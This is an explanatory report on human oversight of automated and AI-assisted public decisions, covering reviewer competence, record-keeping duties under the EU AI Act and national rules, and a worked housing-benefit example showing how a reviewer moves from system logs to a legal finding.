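# Human oversight of automated public decisions: the competence and organisation needed to review them

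## What is human oversight of an automated public decision?

In an automated public decision, software makes or largely determines a public authority's decision about a person or firm. Tax offices, benefit agencies, planning departments and border police use such software. Some of it replaces the official, but more often it does part of the work and an official finishes it. *An Introduction to Automated Decision Making (ADM) and Cyber-Delegation* (Hofmann, 2021) therefore uses a definition that covers anything meant to aid or replace human decision-making.

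Human oversight is the work of people who check the software behind an automated decision and can step in. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically someone with the authority to influence what the system does or what follows from it. This overseer might stop a single decision, reverse it later, or change the settings for all future ones. A case reviewer is an overseer who checks individual outputs, while a system reviewer checks patterns across many cases and the rules, data and software versions behind them. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that developers often build these systems to outperform human experts, and the same experts must then catch the systems' mistakes.

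### The software

Much public automation follows fixed rules. Programmers write out the conditions and steps in advance, and the software applies them in the same way to every case. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, report that in Norway such software already makes most tax decisions on individual taxpayers and handles more than 70% of applications to the state student-loan fund and most applications for housing benefit.

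Because people wrote the rules, people can in principle trace a result back to those rules. The result still involves judgement, because a statute is rarely written like a program and someone has to interpret it before it can be coded. Galetta and Hofmann call it an illusion that full automation could remove discretion and leave only "indubitable" decisions, since in most cases the programming itself contains interpretations of the law.

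With a statistical model, by contrast, developers give the software past cases and their outcomes, and it calculates the weights that best connect the two. In Hofmann's example of a travel visa, the inputs are the applicants' characteristics and the outcome is a grant or a refusal. The trained model then predicts the outcome for a new applicant. Nobody wrote an if-then rule that an overseer could compare with the statute, and the model may have learned a correlation that has no causal link to the result.

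Border searches are a public-sector example of the use of a model that scores people. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describes software that analyses passenger name records (the booking data that airlines hold) and other data, such as social media material that police buy from private companies. The software calculates the probability that a passenger belongs to a certain group of criminals. Police officers choose the probability above which they want to check a passenger.

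A language model is software that can read and write text, and is trained on large amounts of it. An agent built on one can also carry out steps in handling a case. Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’* (2025) describes an agent that searches a county's case-management system for the data needed on a benefits form, enters it in the form, and flags the fields it could not fill. The caseworker reviews the form before submitting it.

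England is trying something more ambitious with planning permission. In June 2026, the councils of Barnet, Camden and Dorset were testing a prototype that sorts and summarises applications and gives the planning officer an initial assessment, according to the UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times*. Householder applications, such as those for loft conversions, make up nearly 70% of planning applications, and the government wants to cut the average time for one from eight weeks to four. Faculty, one of the firms building the tool, describes it in *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system* as a team of AI agents for each officer, which extract the key data and compare them with dozens of plans, frameworks and rules. The developers used Gemini, Google's family of models, according to Google's *Scaling the UK government’s AI vision*. The tool is now called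 PlanAssist. Larter and Thacker (2026) report in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* that it cuts assessment time by up to 58%. In November, GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) reported that the government was extending it to 12 more councils.

Authorities can also combine these techniques, for instance by applying a fixed rule to a score produced by a model. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) treats such hybrids as a separate category.

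### What administrative law requires

The choice of software does not change what makes a public decision lawful. The details vary by country, but the basic requirements are much the same across Europe and predate these systems.

An authority needs a legal basis, meaning a law that gives it the power to decide. Hofmann describes a cascade that runs from the constitution through legislation and executive rules to the individual decision. Software generally belongs at the level of executive rules, because a program settles in advance how the authority will treat a class of cases. The software must therefore stay within what the legislation authorises. Galetta and Hofmann distinguish the legality of a system from the legality of each decision made with its help. A bad decision may be a sign of a bad system, but a flaw in the system does not necessarily make every decision unlawful.

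The authority must correctly establish the facts that the law makes relevant. Where the law grants discretion, meaning a choice between several lawful outcomes, the authority must use it and cannot treat the answer as automatic. Before deciding against someone, it must normally hold a hearing, which can be just a chance to comment in writing and correct mistakes. It must also treat like cases alike. Fixed-rule software can help a good deal with this where many officials handle mass claims, as Galetta and Hofmann point out. However, it also applies a wrong rule to everyone. Machine learning may adapt better but be less consistent.

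The authority then has to give reasons for its decision. Olsen and colleagues explain that this duty grew out of the need to let people challenge decisions in court. It also makes officials test the facts against the legal conditions more carefully, and it shows the person affected that the decision has a legal basis. Olsen and colleagues give an example from Danish law, under which a parent who cares at home for a seriously ill child can claim compensation for lost earnings. An authority that rejects the claim has to refer to the child's illness and to what counts as "serious" under the statute. Even a complete mathematical description of the software would not meet that duty. Olsen and colleagues argue that the law should hold software-supported decisions to the same standard of explanation as purely human ones, and no higher. Whether that is enough is debatable, since a program can repeat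 one mistake thousands of times, but the standard does require that a reviewer be able to find the legal condition, the facts, and the reasoning that connects them.

In an invented case, a claimant earned 24,000 euros from January to June and nothing after that. The law grants 420 euros of housing benefit for any month with income under 1,500 euros, and it lets the authority keep paying in cases of hardship. The system stops the September payment.

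The authority has no discretion over the income limit, so a program can check it, but hardship is a matter of discretion and someone has to look at how the claimant is living. Stopping the payments is also a decision against the claimant, so the rules on hearings and giving reasons apply. It is not clear from the facts so far why the system stopped the payments, and a reviewer would have to find the reason in the record.

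### Where people come in

The definition of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) requires an organisation to set it up deliberately, by appointing people to the task, training them and giving them a place in its structure. The paper divides the work into at least three layers. Its main example is a hospital, but the layers also apply fairly easily to a benefits office, and to fixed-rule software as well as AI.

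- **Real-time oversight** concerns single outputs. The overseer halts, changes or overrides an output before it does harm. In the hospital, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In the benefits office, a caseworker looks at the September stop before it takes effect.
- **Systemic oversight** concerns the system's behaviour over many cases. The overseer might retrain a model, redesign the software, or change how the staff around it work. For housing benefit, this could mean comparing all the stops in September with those in August and correcting a rule.
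- **Compliance oversight** concerns legal and contractual obligations. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order the retraining of a model. An authority's legal department or internal auditors could order a change to the benefits software in much the same way.

The real-time layer fits public decisions imperfectly. Gaube and colleagues define it by intervention before the harm, but officials often review a decision after it has taken effect, when the person affected objects. A case reviewer may intervene before the harm or review the decision afterwards.

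The layers describe roles, so one person can hold several. A radiologist who uses the diagnostic software can override a result and also report a pattern of errors to the people who maintain it. A caseworker could do the same, and reporting matters as much as overriding. A caseworker looking at one stopped payment cannot tell whether two thousand other claimants have lost theirs for the same reason, and restarting that payment does not prevent the same stop in October.

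Oversight can fail even when someone is appointed to each layer. Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs to achieve this. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer who can only watch lacks it, and so does one who has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or actions that the workplace ignores by default. A caseworker has a pseudo-option if they can restart the housing benefit on screen but the next overnight run stops it again.

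*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to do the job of oversight. The overseer has to understand what the system is doing, which risks exist, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. Some of this knowledge may be legal or social, and it doesn't have to be complete.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion and boredom both undermine it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that an ordinary person's mind would wander.

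*Fitting intentions* are the will to do the job properly. Ill will can undermine them, but conflicting duties are probably a more common problem. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must both prevent unfair results from a hiring system and invite only the best-looking candidates. A caseworker in the benefits office faces a similar conflict when responsible for both correct payments and a quota of closed cases. Demands for accountability can also backfire. An overseer who must file a report after each override, and who doubts that the explanation will satisfy anyone, may leave a wrong output alone.

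Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility also requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On their account, then, an authority cannot fairly blame a reviewer for the result if it gave that reviewer no real power or no usable information. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the four conditions and adds advice from the psychology of work. According to the paper, designers cannot stop a person with bad intentions, but they can make good intentions more likely by making the work more motivating and satisfying.

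Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the conditions vague. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much of it a given setting needs. An authority can use the list to identify what a reviewer's position lacks, but cannot tell from the list alone whether the oversight is good enough.

### Approval without review

Wagner calls it quasi-automation when the conditions fail but the person stays in place. A human formally takes the decision, but only as a rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated process.

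In Wagner's case of border searches, an officer is in theory free to ignore the software's suggestion. But an EU border guard has 12 seconds on average to judge a traveller, according to a figure Wagner takes from the EU border agency Frontex, and is unlikely to have much longer to judge a computer's output. Police forces also use the searches to test and calibrate the software, which gives officers another reason to carry out every one. Wagner's claim that officers hardly ever disregard a lead rests on conversations with people who know the field, which are weaker evidence than a count of ignored leads would be. If the claim is right, the software decides whom to search, even though the officer is liable.

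Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation. The reviewer has little time, poor qualifications for the task, little support and incomplete information, and must adapt to the system when the system should serve the reviewer. Heavy personal liability is another sign, because it suggests that the organisation wants someone to blame. The last sign is that the reviewer seldom disagrees with the system. But if a fixed-rule system is right in nearly every case, a conscientious reviewer will also agree nearly every time, so a low rate of disagreement is hard to interpret without knowing how much time and information the reviewer had.

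Galetta and Hofmann describe the same official as "pushing the final button" on a result that is virtually impossible to double-check. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other information shows it is wrong, is part of the problem, but they doubt that psychology explains all of it. The official often has no practical way to search all the databases by hand, and would have to justify the extra time if there were one. The apparent bias may be the result of a procedure that pushes everyone towards the same outcome.

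The distinction matters legally because EU data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Wagner worries that an organisation can avoid such rules by adding a person who approves everything. Meaningful human involvement requires review by a person who can change the outcome and actually considers it.

PlanAssist could end up on either side of that line. In *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), the UK housing ministry (MHCLG) promises that a planning officer will always take part, and leaves the officer to balance competing considerations, apply knowledge of the local context and weigh the effects on people's homes. The ministry also sets a long-term goal of "near instant processing for routine decisions". The picture with GadgetBond's report shows a householder application under a green stamp reading "PlanAssist Recommended Approval - for planner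 review". Sterz and colleagues warn that people who see a system's output first tend to notice information that agrees with it. An officer who opens a file with that stamp still formally makes the decision, but may have little influence on it without both the time to read the plans and a practical way to refuse.

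## What records does an automated decision leave, and what must be documented?

A caseworker who wants to know why the system stopped the September payment can look at records *from* the system and records *about* it, a distinction made in *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025).

Records from the benefits system show how it ran. They would include the income figure the program used for September and its source, the version of the rule, the result, and whatever staff did on screen. Much of this is in logs, which are automatic, time-stamped lists of what a system did. Records about the system show how people commissioned, built, tested and introduced it. They would include the authority's legal analysis of what counts as income in a month, the tests of the program, the approval to start using it, and the manual caseworkers used to learn how to operate it.

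The caseworker needs both the log and the legal analysis. The log can show that the program compared a certain figure with the limit of 1,500 euros, but only the legal analysis can show why the authority thought that was the right figure. Design documents describe what should happen, but Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) warn in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that daily practice tends to differ from the specification.

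Software can't record everything on its own. If a caseworker restarts a payment, the log can capture who did it and when, but it will include the reason only if the caseworker writes it down. Chappidi and colleagues call automatic record-keeping "passive" and record-keeping that needs human input "active".

### The reviewability framework

Cobbe and colleagues want authorities to design an automated process so that someone can later review all of it, a property they call reviewability. They take the idea from English administrative law, where courts mostly ask whether an authority reached its decision properly and rarely whether the decision was right. Authorities have no general duty under English law to give reasons, so a court may have to judge the process from other evidence.

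A court can check whether an official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can make the same check on a machine-learning model without understanding its mathematics, by looking at the factors the designer chose, the training data, the data entered in the case, and the output. They acknowledge that this is harder when a model uses a permitted factor as a stand-in for an irrelevant one.

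Their framework has four stages, which they divide into twelve steps.

When an authority decides to commission a system, it should record what the system is for and why the authority needs it, and keep the board minutes and consultants' reports behind that choice. It should also keep any impact assessment, and record who carried it out and what changed as a result. Procurement leaves tenders, contracts, specifications and acceptance criteria. The contract should let the authority audit the supplier or compel it to hand over information. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rent subsidies, because a third party held intellectual property in it.

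Model building covers collecting and preparing data, then training and testing the model. The authority needs a record of the data's provenance, which means where the data came from and how people changed them. Developers should also record how they filled in missing values, which stand-ins they used for things they could not measure, and which options they rejected. The test records should include the definition of success, because that is often a value judgement. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of an American model that predicted reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had given Black defendants medium or high risk scores at more than twice the rate of white defendants. The developers replied that the model was fair because defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. In practice a model could not satisfy both definitions of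 fairness, so a reviewer needs to know which one the authority chose.

Cobbe and colleagues wrote the framework with machine learning in mind, though they think it can apply to other software. Fixed-rule software has no training data, but at an equivalent stage someone turns the statute into conditions a program can check. The records for that stage would be the chosen interpretation, the name of whoever approved it, and the test cases.

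The decision-making stage starts with deployment, for which the records should include operating procedures, staff training materials and details of who can access what. The records of each use should include the system's inputs and outputs, the software version, the time, and any exceptional events. Cobbe and colleagues also include how the system presents information to its users. For PlanAssist, a reviewer could use such a record to establish whether the planning officer saw the recommendation to approve before or after reading the plans. Records made after the decision should cover its consequences, such as the letter to the applicant, later quality checks, and any further process that the decision set off.

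An auditor should record the reason for the audit, the method, the findings and any repairs that followed. When the authority discloses information to a court or a claimant, it should record what it released, to whom and on what legal basis.

In their framework, Cobbe and colleagues suggest keeping only information that is accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people who will review it. Storing everything costs money and puts privacy at risk, and a reviewer may be unable to find the important part in a mass of records. Cobbe and colleagues leave the exact contents to people who know the system and the field, so an authority that adopts the framework still has to decide what to log.

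### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires documentation for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to help examine applications for visas, asylum and residence permits. Building permits and tax assessments do not appear on the list. The Act divides the documentation duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. An authority that builds its own software can be both.

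Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before the system goes into use and keep it up to date. The documentation must allow regulators to assess whether the system complies with the Act. Annex IV sets out the minimum contents, starting with a general description of the system: its purpose, its version and how that relates to earlier ones, the other software it interacts with, and the hardware it runs on. Article 12 requires that the system be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Three other articles set the retention periods.

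| Article | Who must keep the record | Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Provider | Technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 19 | Provider | Logs under its control | Six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Logs under its control | Six months |

Under these periods, if the claimant objects to the September stop the following May, the provider must still have the design papers, but the log of what the program did may be gone when the reviewer needs it. Six months is only the minimum, however. Articles 19 and 26(6) require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and other EU or national law can set a different one. A period that ends while people can still challenge the decision seems hard to call appropriate.

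Article 12 requires the system to log events that are relevant for spotting risks and substantial modifications, for the provider's monitoring after sale, and for the deployer's monitoring in use. It lists specific minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

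The Act requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose and leaves providers to work out what that means. It does not list what a housing benefit system must log, such as the rule version, the income data or the caseworker's name. One provider could reasonably conclude that the system must log the income figure it used, but another might log only errors and updates. An authority that wants the income figure logged would do well to require this in the contract.

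Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, the groups it is likely to affect, the risks to those groups, the arrangements for human oversight, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. These points do not include how the software interprets the statute.

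It is also uncertain how much fixed-rule software the Act covers. Under its definition, a system counts as AI only if it "infers" how to generate its output. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) explains that the European Commission's guidelines count expert systems, which apply coded knowledge to a case, as AI, but not linear regression, a simple statistical method. The Commission also concedes in the guidelines that nobody can draw up an exhaustive list. A program that only compares an income with a limit could well fall outside the Act, even if it stops thousands of payments.

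None of these duties applies to benefits or visa systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that the Act's right to an explanation has applied since August 2026, so for 16 months people can ask for explanations while the duties to keep the records behind them are not yet in force.

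Mahale is mainly concerned with AI agents. Nobody has established what an agent's log must contain for a reviewer to trace the cause of a decision. Each step an agent takes in a case, such as searching a database, can change what it does next. Mahale simulated a chain of four steps with a known answer. One step retrieved the information that drove the result, another acted on it, and the other two had no effect.

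A reviewer could try to find the cause of a refusal by changing one of the agent's steps, rerunning the rest and checking whether the result changes. When Mahale did this with fresh randomness, a step with no effect got the same score as the decisive retrieval. With the original randomness, steps with no effect correctly scored zero, but the decisive retrieval also scored zero in about one run in ten because its direct and indirect effects cancelled out. A list of the agent's steps is therefore not enough to identify which one caused a refusal, and Mahale proposes that the log also store the randomness. These results come from an artificial example, so it is unknown how often the problem would arise in a benefits office.

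### National rules in Finland and Canada

Finland has rules for the simpler software that the AI Act may not cover. Hirvonen (2023) describes the government's 2022 bill as limited to rule-based, fully automated decisions. According to the transport agency Traficom, the resulting legislation took effect on 1 May 2023 and regulates the design, documentation, deployment and monitoring of such decisions. Authorities that already used automation had until 31 October 2024 to adapt, according to Finnish Customs.

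In Finland, the central document is the deployment decision. An authority makes a separate one for each type of matter that it automates, explaining the grounds for doing so and the laws that apply, according to *Automated decision-making* by the Legal Register Centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus). Under section 53 g of the act published by Finlex (2023), the decision that a person receives must state whether the authority resolved the matter automatically and where to find the deployment decision. If the housing-benefit case were Finnish, the claimant could use the letter about September to find the authority's legal basis for automating it. A reviewer would probably still need the design documentation to see how the programmers interpreted "income".

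The Finnish rules do not apply when an official takes part in the decision. PRH, the Finnish Patent and Registration Office, also has software that drafts decisions for its officers, and it does not count this as automated decision-making under the act. A tool like PlanAssist would be excluded for the same reason. This is a considerable gap, since a draft can determine the outcome if the officer has no time to check it.

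Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies that deploy such systems to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which covers effects on rights, fairness and administrative accountability. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) notes that the assessment works mainly as a check in advance. It documents the system rather than individual decisions, so a reviewer of a single case would also need the logs.

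### How staff respond to record-keeping

A duty to keep records also changes the work being recorded. Chappidi and colleagues call this *accountability capture*, adapting the term from Philip Agre, who argued in 1993 that organisations have to rearrange work before computers can track it. In their account, an organisation decides which parts of an activity to record and makes its staff work in a way that produces those records, and the staff then adjust to the recording. In one of their examples, employers tracked office attendance by counting badge swipes. Some employees swiped in and left, and Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours.

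To see how common such effects are, Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. They recruited 400 professionals with software experience through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and invited those who said they worked with algorithmic systems to take the full survey until 100 had done so. The participants came from 21 countries and sectors such as commerce, professional services and finance. Most had five years' experience or less.

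Systems already recorded information automatically in 87% of these organisations, and 47% kept some records by hand. The most common reason for keeping records was to monitor or improve the system's performance (74%), followed by checking that it worked correctly and finding faults (65%). Most respondents seemed content with what their organisation kept, and only 15% said it was not recording something it should or would like to record. However, 16% had found problems in their records, such as missing details or irrelevant information.

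Of the respondents, 58% said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and nearly all of them considered the change positive. Some described colleagues who had become more careful with customers' details. But 23% reported that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One respondent said staff had altered large amounts of data to meet performance targets, then changed the data back after the audit.

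These percentages are a poor guide to how often this happens in public authorities, because the sample was small and mostly private-sector, and the respondents were describing their colleagues' behaviour as well as their own. Still, the same thing could happen in a benefits office. If every override requires a written justification and every approval takes one click, the records may show broad agreement with the software because agreeing is less work. A log that staff can edit without leaving a trace is also weak evidence of what happened.

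### Public registers

Some authorities publish part of their documentation in an algorithm register, a public database of the systems they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki started the first city registers in September 2020. Peljto and colleagues cite a count of 34 registers in the EU by 2025 and report that the UK made its transparency standard mandatory for central government departments in 2024.

The registers' coverage is patchy. Dutch research cited by Peljto and colleagues found that more than half of the municipalities had registered nothing, and that only 5% of the entries included a fundamental-rights assessment. Other researchers noted that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers left out sensitive uses such as welfare fraud detection. Peljto and colleagues audited two German platforms against a proposal for a national register and found gaps, particularly in the documentation of training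 data and risk assessments. The Dutch research also found, however, that filling in an entry made officials think about a system's legal basis and risks.

Canada's government released its first federal register in November 2025, with entries from 42 departments and agencies. Das and colleagues analysed all 409 systems in it and found that 86% serve internal purposes. About a quarter of the entries (24.4%) do not specify the data the system uses. Few explain how staff learn to interpret the output or recognise a failure, and many do not mention errors or uncertainty, even for systems that classify or summarise documents. An overseer would need this information. However, Das and colleagues studied only the entries, and an agency may well have training manuals that its entries do not mention.

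de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, did get to see some of the documents behind an entry. They studied Avola, a fixed-rule system that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Legal experts validate the coded rules, and the caseworker makes the final decision. The researchers worked with eight people: four municipal employees, two members of the municipal ombudsman's staff and two people from civil-society organisations. They interviewed the municipal employees, and in workshops most of the participants mapped how the city uses and controls the system.

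The public entry for Avola lists the datasets, the articles of law that the system implements, and the complaints procedure. It records only that the city carried out the assessments of data protection and fundamental rights. The civil-society participants wanted to know who had taken part, and whether the assessments still applied to the version of Avola now in use.

The city then gave the researchers the fundamental-rights assessment itself. It mentions "legal tests" before deployment but does not describe them. The entry for error metrics states that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The researchers found no evidence of rights violations and acknowledge that the company behind Avola may test it rigorously without the results being recorded in the assessment. Based on an interview with a municipal employee, they attribute the lack of detail to a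 probable shortage of expertise or resources.

De Troya and colleagues use these gaps to work out how oversight could fail. In one hypothetical scenario, a citizen who has lost a benefit complains to the ombudsman, who asks the city how Avola implements the law and receives the assessment. The ombudsman learns that someone tested the rules, but not which situations they tested or what results they expected, and so may be unable to answer the complaint. An ombudsman with investigative powers could demand more, but could only get test results that somebody had kept. A list of the tested situations, with the result the lawyers expected in each and the version of Avola they tested, would be enough to check whether anyone had considered a case like the citizen's.

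## How does a reviewer get from a record to a legal finding?

In the housing-benefit case, the log entry for September reads "income 2,000, limit 1,500, stop". This accurately records that the program stopped the benefit because income exceeded the limit. The reviewer still has to make a legal finding, which is a conclusion about whether the case met a legal condition. The review has to start from the statute, because the log shows only the conditions that the programmers thought of.

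### From the statute to the case file

The reviewer first finds the provision in force on the relevant date, here in September, because the text may have changed by the time the claimant objects. The statute and the software can each change without the other, so the reviewer also needs to know which version of the software ran in September. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US agencies keep a dossier on the versions of each AI system. The law would also define when an update amounts to amending the rule the system applies, and the agency would then have to follow a set procedure. The idea suits fixed-rule software as well. If a programmer replaces monthly income with an annual average, the authority has changed the rule, even if the change appears in the release notes as a new data source.

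Next, the reviewer splits the provision into conditions. For housing benefit, the first is an income under 1,500 euros "in that month", and hardship matters only if the claimant does not meet that condition. The rules on hearings and reasons add two more conditions. The phrase "in that month" sets the period over which income counts, and a programmer can easily overlook it.

The third step is to look for the data field and the coded rule that correspond to each condition.

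| Question under the law | What the log contains | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Was the claimant's income in September under 1,500 euros? | "income 2,000, limit 1,500" | Wage data by month; the authority's legal analysis of "income" |
| If not, did anyone consider hardship? | No field | Case notes; the options on the caseworker's screen |
| Could the claimant comment before the stop? | No field | Letters sent and received |
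| What reasons did the authority give? | "stop" | The decision letter |

A reviewer who works from the statute will quickly notice that the log has no field for hardship. The problem with income is harder to spot because the log has a field called "income".

The reviewer's fourth step is therefore to trace each value to its source. The wage data show that the claimant earned 24,000 euros this year, and the design document shows that the program divides the year's earnings by 12, which gives the 2,000. But the statute counts the income earned in the month itself, and the claimant earned nothing in September. That is below the 1,500 threshold, so the authority owes the claimant 420 euros.

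Nobody could have worked this out from the log alone. A neighbour who earns 2,000 euros every month would have an identical log entry but really would be over the limit. Rerunning the program would not help either, because it would produce the same 2,000 and the same stop. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) makes the general point that a log can accurately record the data a system received and still differ from the data it should have received.

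Even a test that compares the program's results with the correct ones can miss this error. Suppose the program used the same monthly average of 2,000 euros all year, and the claimant earned 4,000 euros a month from January to June. The program was right to treat the claimant as over the 1,500-euro limit in those months, because both figures exceed it. From July to December it was wrong every month, which would cost the claimant 2,520 euros. Someone who tested only the spring payments would have found no wrong results.

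Other claimants gain from the error. A person who earned 2,000 euros a month until June and nothing afterwards averages 1,000 over the year, so the program pays them for the six months when they were over the limit. A case reviewer can correct the September payment, but a system reviewer has to search for everyone whose income changed during the year.

The fifth step is to check the use of discretion. Even if the claimant's income had really been 2,000 euros, the authority could have kept paying because of hardship, so someone needed to consider that before the payment stopped. The reviewer asks whether an official had a practical way to do so, and whether one did. The missing field does not prove that nobody did, since a caseworker may have written a note elsewhere. But if the program stopped the payment in an overnight run, straight after comparing the two figures, nobody can have considered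 hardship. This does not change what the claimant is owed, but it matters for the neighbour, whose payment may have been stopped unlawfully even though the income figure was right.

Finally, the reviewer compares the stated reasons with what happened. Suppose the letter reads "Your income in September was above the limit." This formally meets the standard Olsen and colleagues describe, because it refers to the legal condition and a fact relevant to it. But the fact is wrong, and the program never used September's income. If the letter had shown the actual calculation, the claimant could have spotted the mistake without a reviewer.

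A reviewer normally judges the decision by the reasons the authority had when it stopped the payment. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a 2020 ruling in which the US Supreme Court let agencies elaborate later on their original reasons but not add new ones. EU courts treat inadequate reasons as a defect whether or not the decision was lawful in substance. For September, the reviewer therefore reports both that the authority owes 420 euros and that it gave a false reason for not paying.

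The finding on the money can briefly state that the statute in force in September granted 420 euros for a month with income under 1,500 euros, that the wage data showed the claimant had no income that month, and that the program instead used a twelfth of the annual income. Anyone who disagrees can then see which step to dispute.

With a statistical model, the third step differs because there is no coded rule to match. If a model had flagged the claimant as a fraud risk, the reviewer would have to ask which condition the score was evidence for, and whether anyone had established that condition by other means. According to Solozobov, the record for such a system should include the versions of both the model and the software that prepared the data.

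If a fixed rule acts on the score, the record must also include the threshold. In Solozobov's example, a bank transaction scores 0.72 and passes because human review starts at 0.75, but it later turns out to be fraudulent. The model may have scored it wrongly, or the threshold may have been wrong for that type of transaction. A reviewer cannot tell which from a log that records only "pass".

### When a record can answer a legal question

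Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, generalises the problem with the September log into a criterion. A record is enough to answer a yes-or-no question if some procedure can reliably reach the right answer from the record alone. No such procedure exists if two cases with different right answers leave the same record, as the claimant's and the neighbour's do.

Janssen argues that a record can answer a legal question about specific events only if it has two features. One is *typing*, which ties a recorded event to a legal category, such as a wage payment to "income" under the statute. The other is the *relation* on which the answer depends, such as where a figure came from, who had authority over a step, or whether a permission was still valid at the time. In the September case, this relation is the link between the wages and the month the claimant earned them.

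An entry with both features might read "income under section 4 for September: 0 euros, from the employer's monthly report". A reviewer could answer the income question from that entry if it was true.

Janssen supports the criterion by working through four questions. One is whether a human could have intervened. That depends on whether someone had the authority and time to stop the action, but a bare log shows only that the action ran, when it ran, and that the system permitted it. Another is whether delegated authority was valid when it was used, and a log of the use does not show whether someone had already revoked it.

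Neither feature can replace the other. A record without typing might show that data left the building but not that the law protected those data. A record with typing but without the relation might label two events correctly but not show whether one led to the other.

The argument is nearly true by definition, because Janssen assumes a log that lacks the information needed to answer the question. Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if the records now in use already had both features. The criterion is still useful to someone who designs or buys a system, because it identifies improvements that would not help. Protecting the September log against tampering would prove that nobody had altered the 2,000, but would not show what the 2,000 was. Nor would logging ten times as many events of the same kind. Janssen adds that a log could satisfy the AI Act's duty to record events and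 still be no evidence that effective oversight was possible, but does not claim that the Act requires any particular format.

The criterion is necessary but not sufficient. If the program had labelled its average "September income", the entry would have had the right form but been false. In Janssen's words, the criterion "buys legibility, not truthfulness". It also leaves out fairness, non-discrimination and robustness, because these are properties of many decisions together. A record can show whether an official considered hardship, but deciding whether the claimant's situation amounted to hardship still takes legal judgement.

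Janssen plans to test the criterion on three panels of practitioners from fields such as data protection and audit. All three would answer the same four questions about the same cases, taken from a sample of EU enforcement cases on automated decisions. One panel would see only a log of events, times and permissions. The second would also see where the data came from, and the third would get typing as well. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine", and two independent coders would establish the right answers beforehand.

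If the panel with the bare log did as well as the third panel on questions that depend on a relation, the criterion would be false or trivial. If the second panel matched the third on questions that depend on typing, typing would look unnecessary. But no panel would get typing without the relation, so the test could not show whether typing alone is ever enough. As of the July 2026 version, Janssen had not yet recruited anyone, so there were no results.

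### Record sufficiency

Brandes starts from the whole decision and calls its record *sufficient* if it meets two requirements. The record must be true, and a later reader who has only the record and the items it cites must be able to explain the decision, see the limits of what it establishes, derive it again or see why that is impossible, and challenge it.

Brandes derives ten questions from the four uses, and a reader must be able to answer all of them from the record. Some are obvious, such as who decided, on what material and under which rule. Others are easy to forget, such as what the decision does not establish, what must stay true for it to hold, and where someone can challenge it. Each question is included because a reader needs the answer for at least one of the four uses.

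Much of this overlaps with Janssen's criterion, but Brandes is more explicit about who or what can check a record. Software can check *conformance*, meaning that the required fields exist, have content and do not contradict each other. Only a reader can judge *adequacy*, meaning whether the answers are specific enough to use. Nobody can establish *fidelity*, meaning whether the record is true, from the record alone. A record can be sufficient even if the decision was wrong on its *merits*.

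Suppose the September record had read "income: 24,000 euros earned this year, divided by 12; hardship: not considered". It would have described a flawed decision accurately on these two points, and a reviewer would have quickly found both errors by checking the statute. Now suppose it had read "September income: 2,000 euros; hardship: considered and rejected". That record would be false, but it could pass every automatic check. The reviewer would need the employer's wage data or some other evidence outside the authority's control to expose it.

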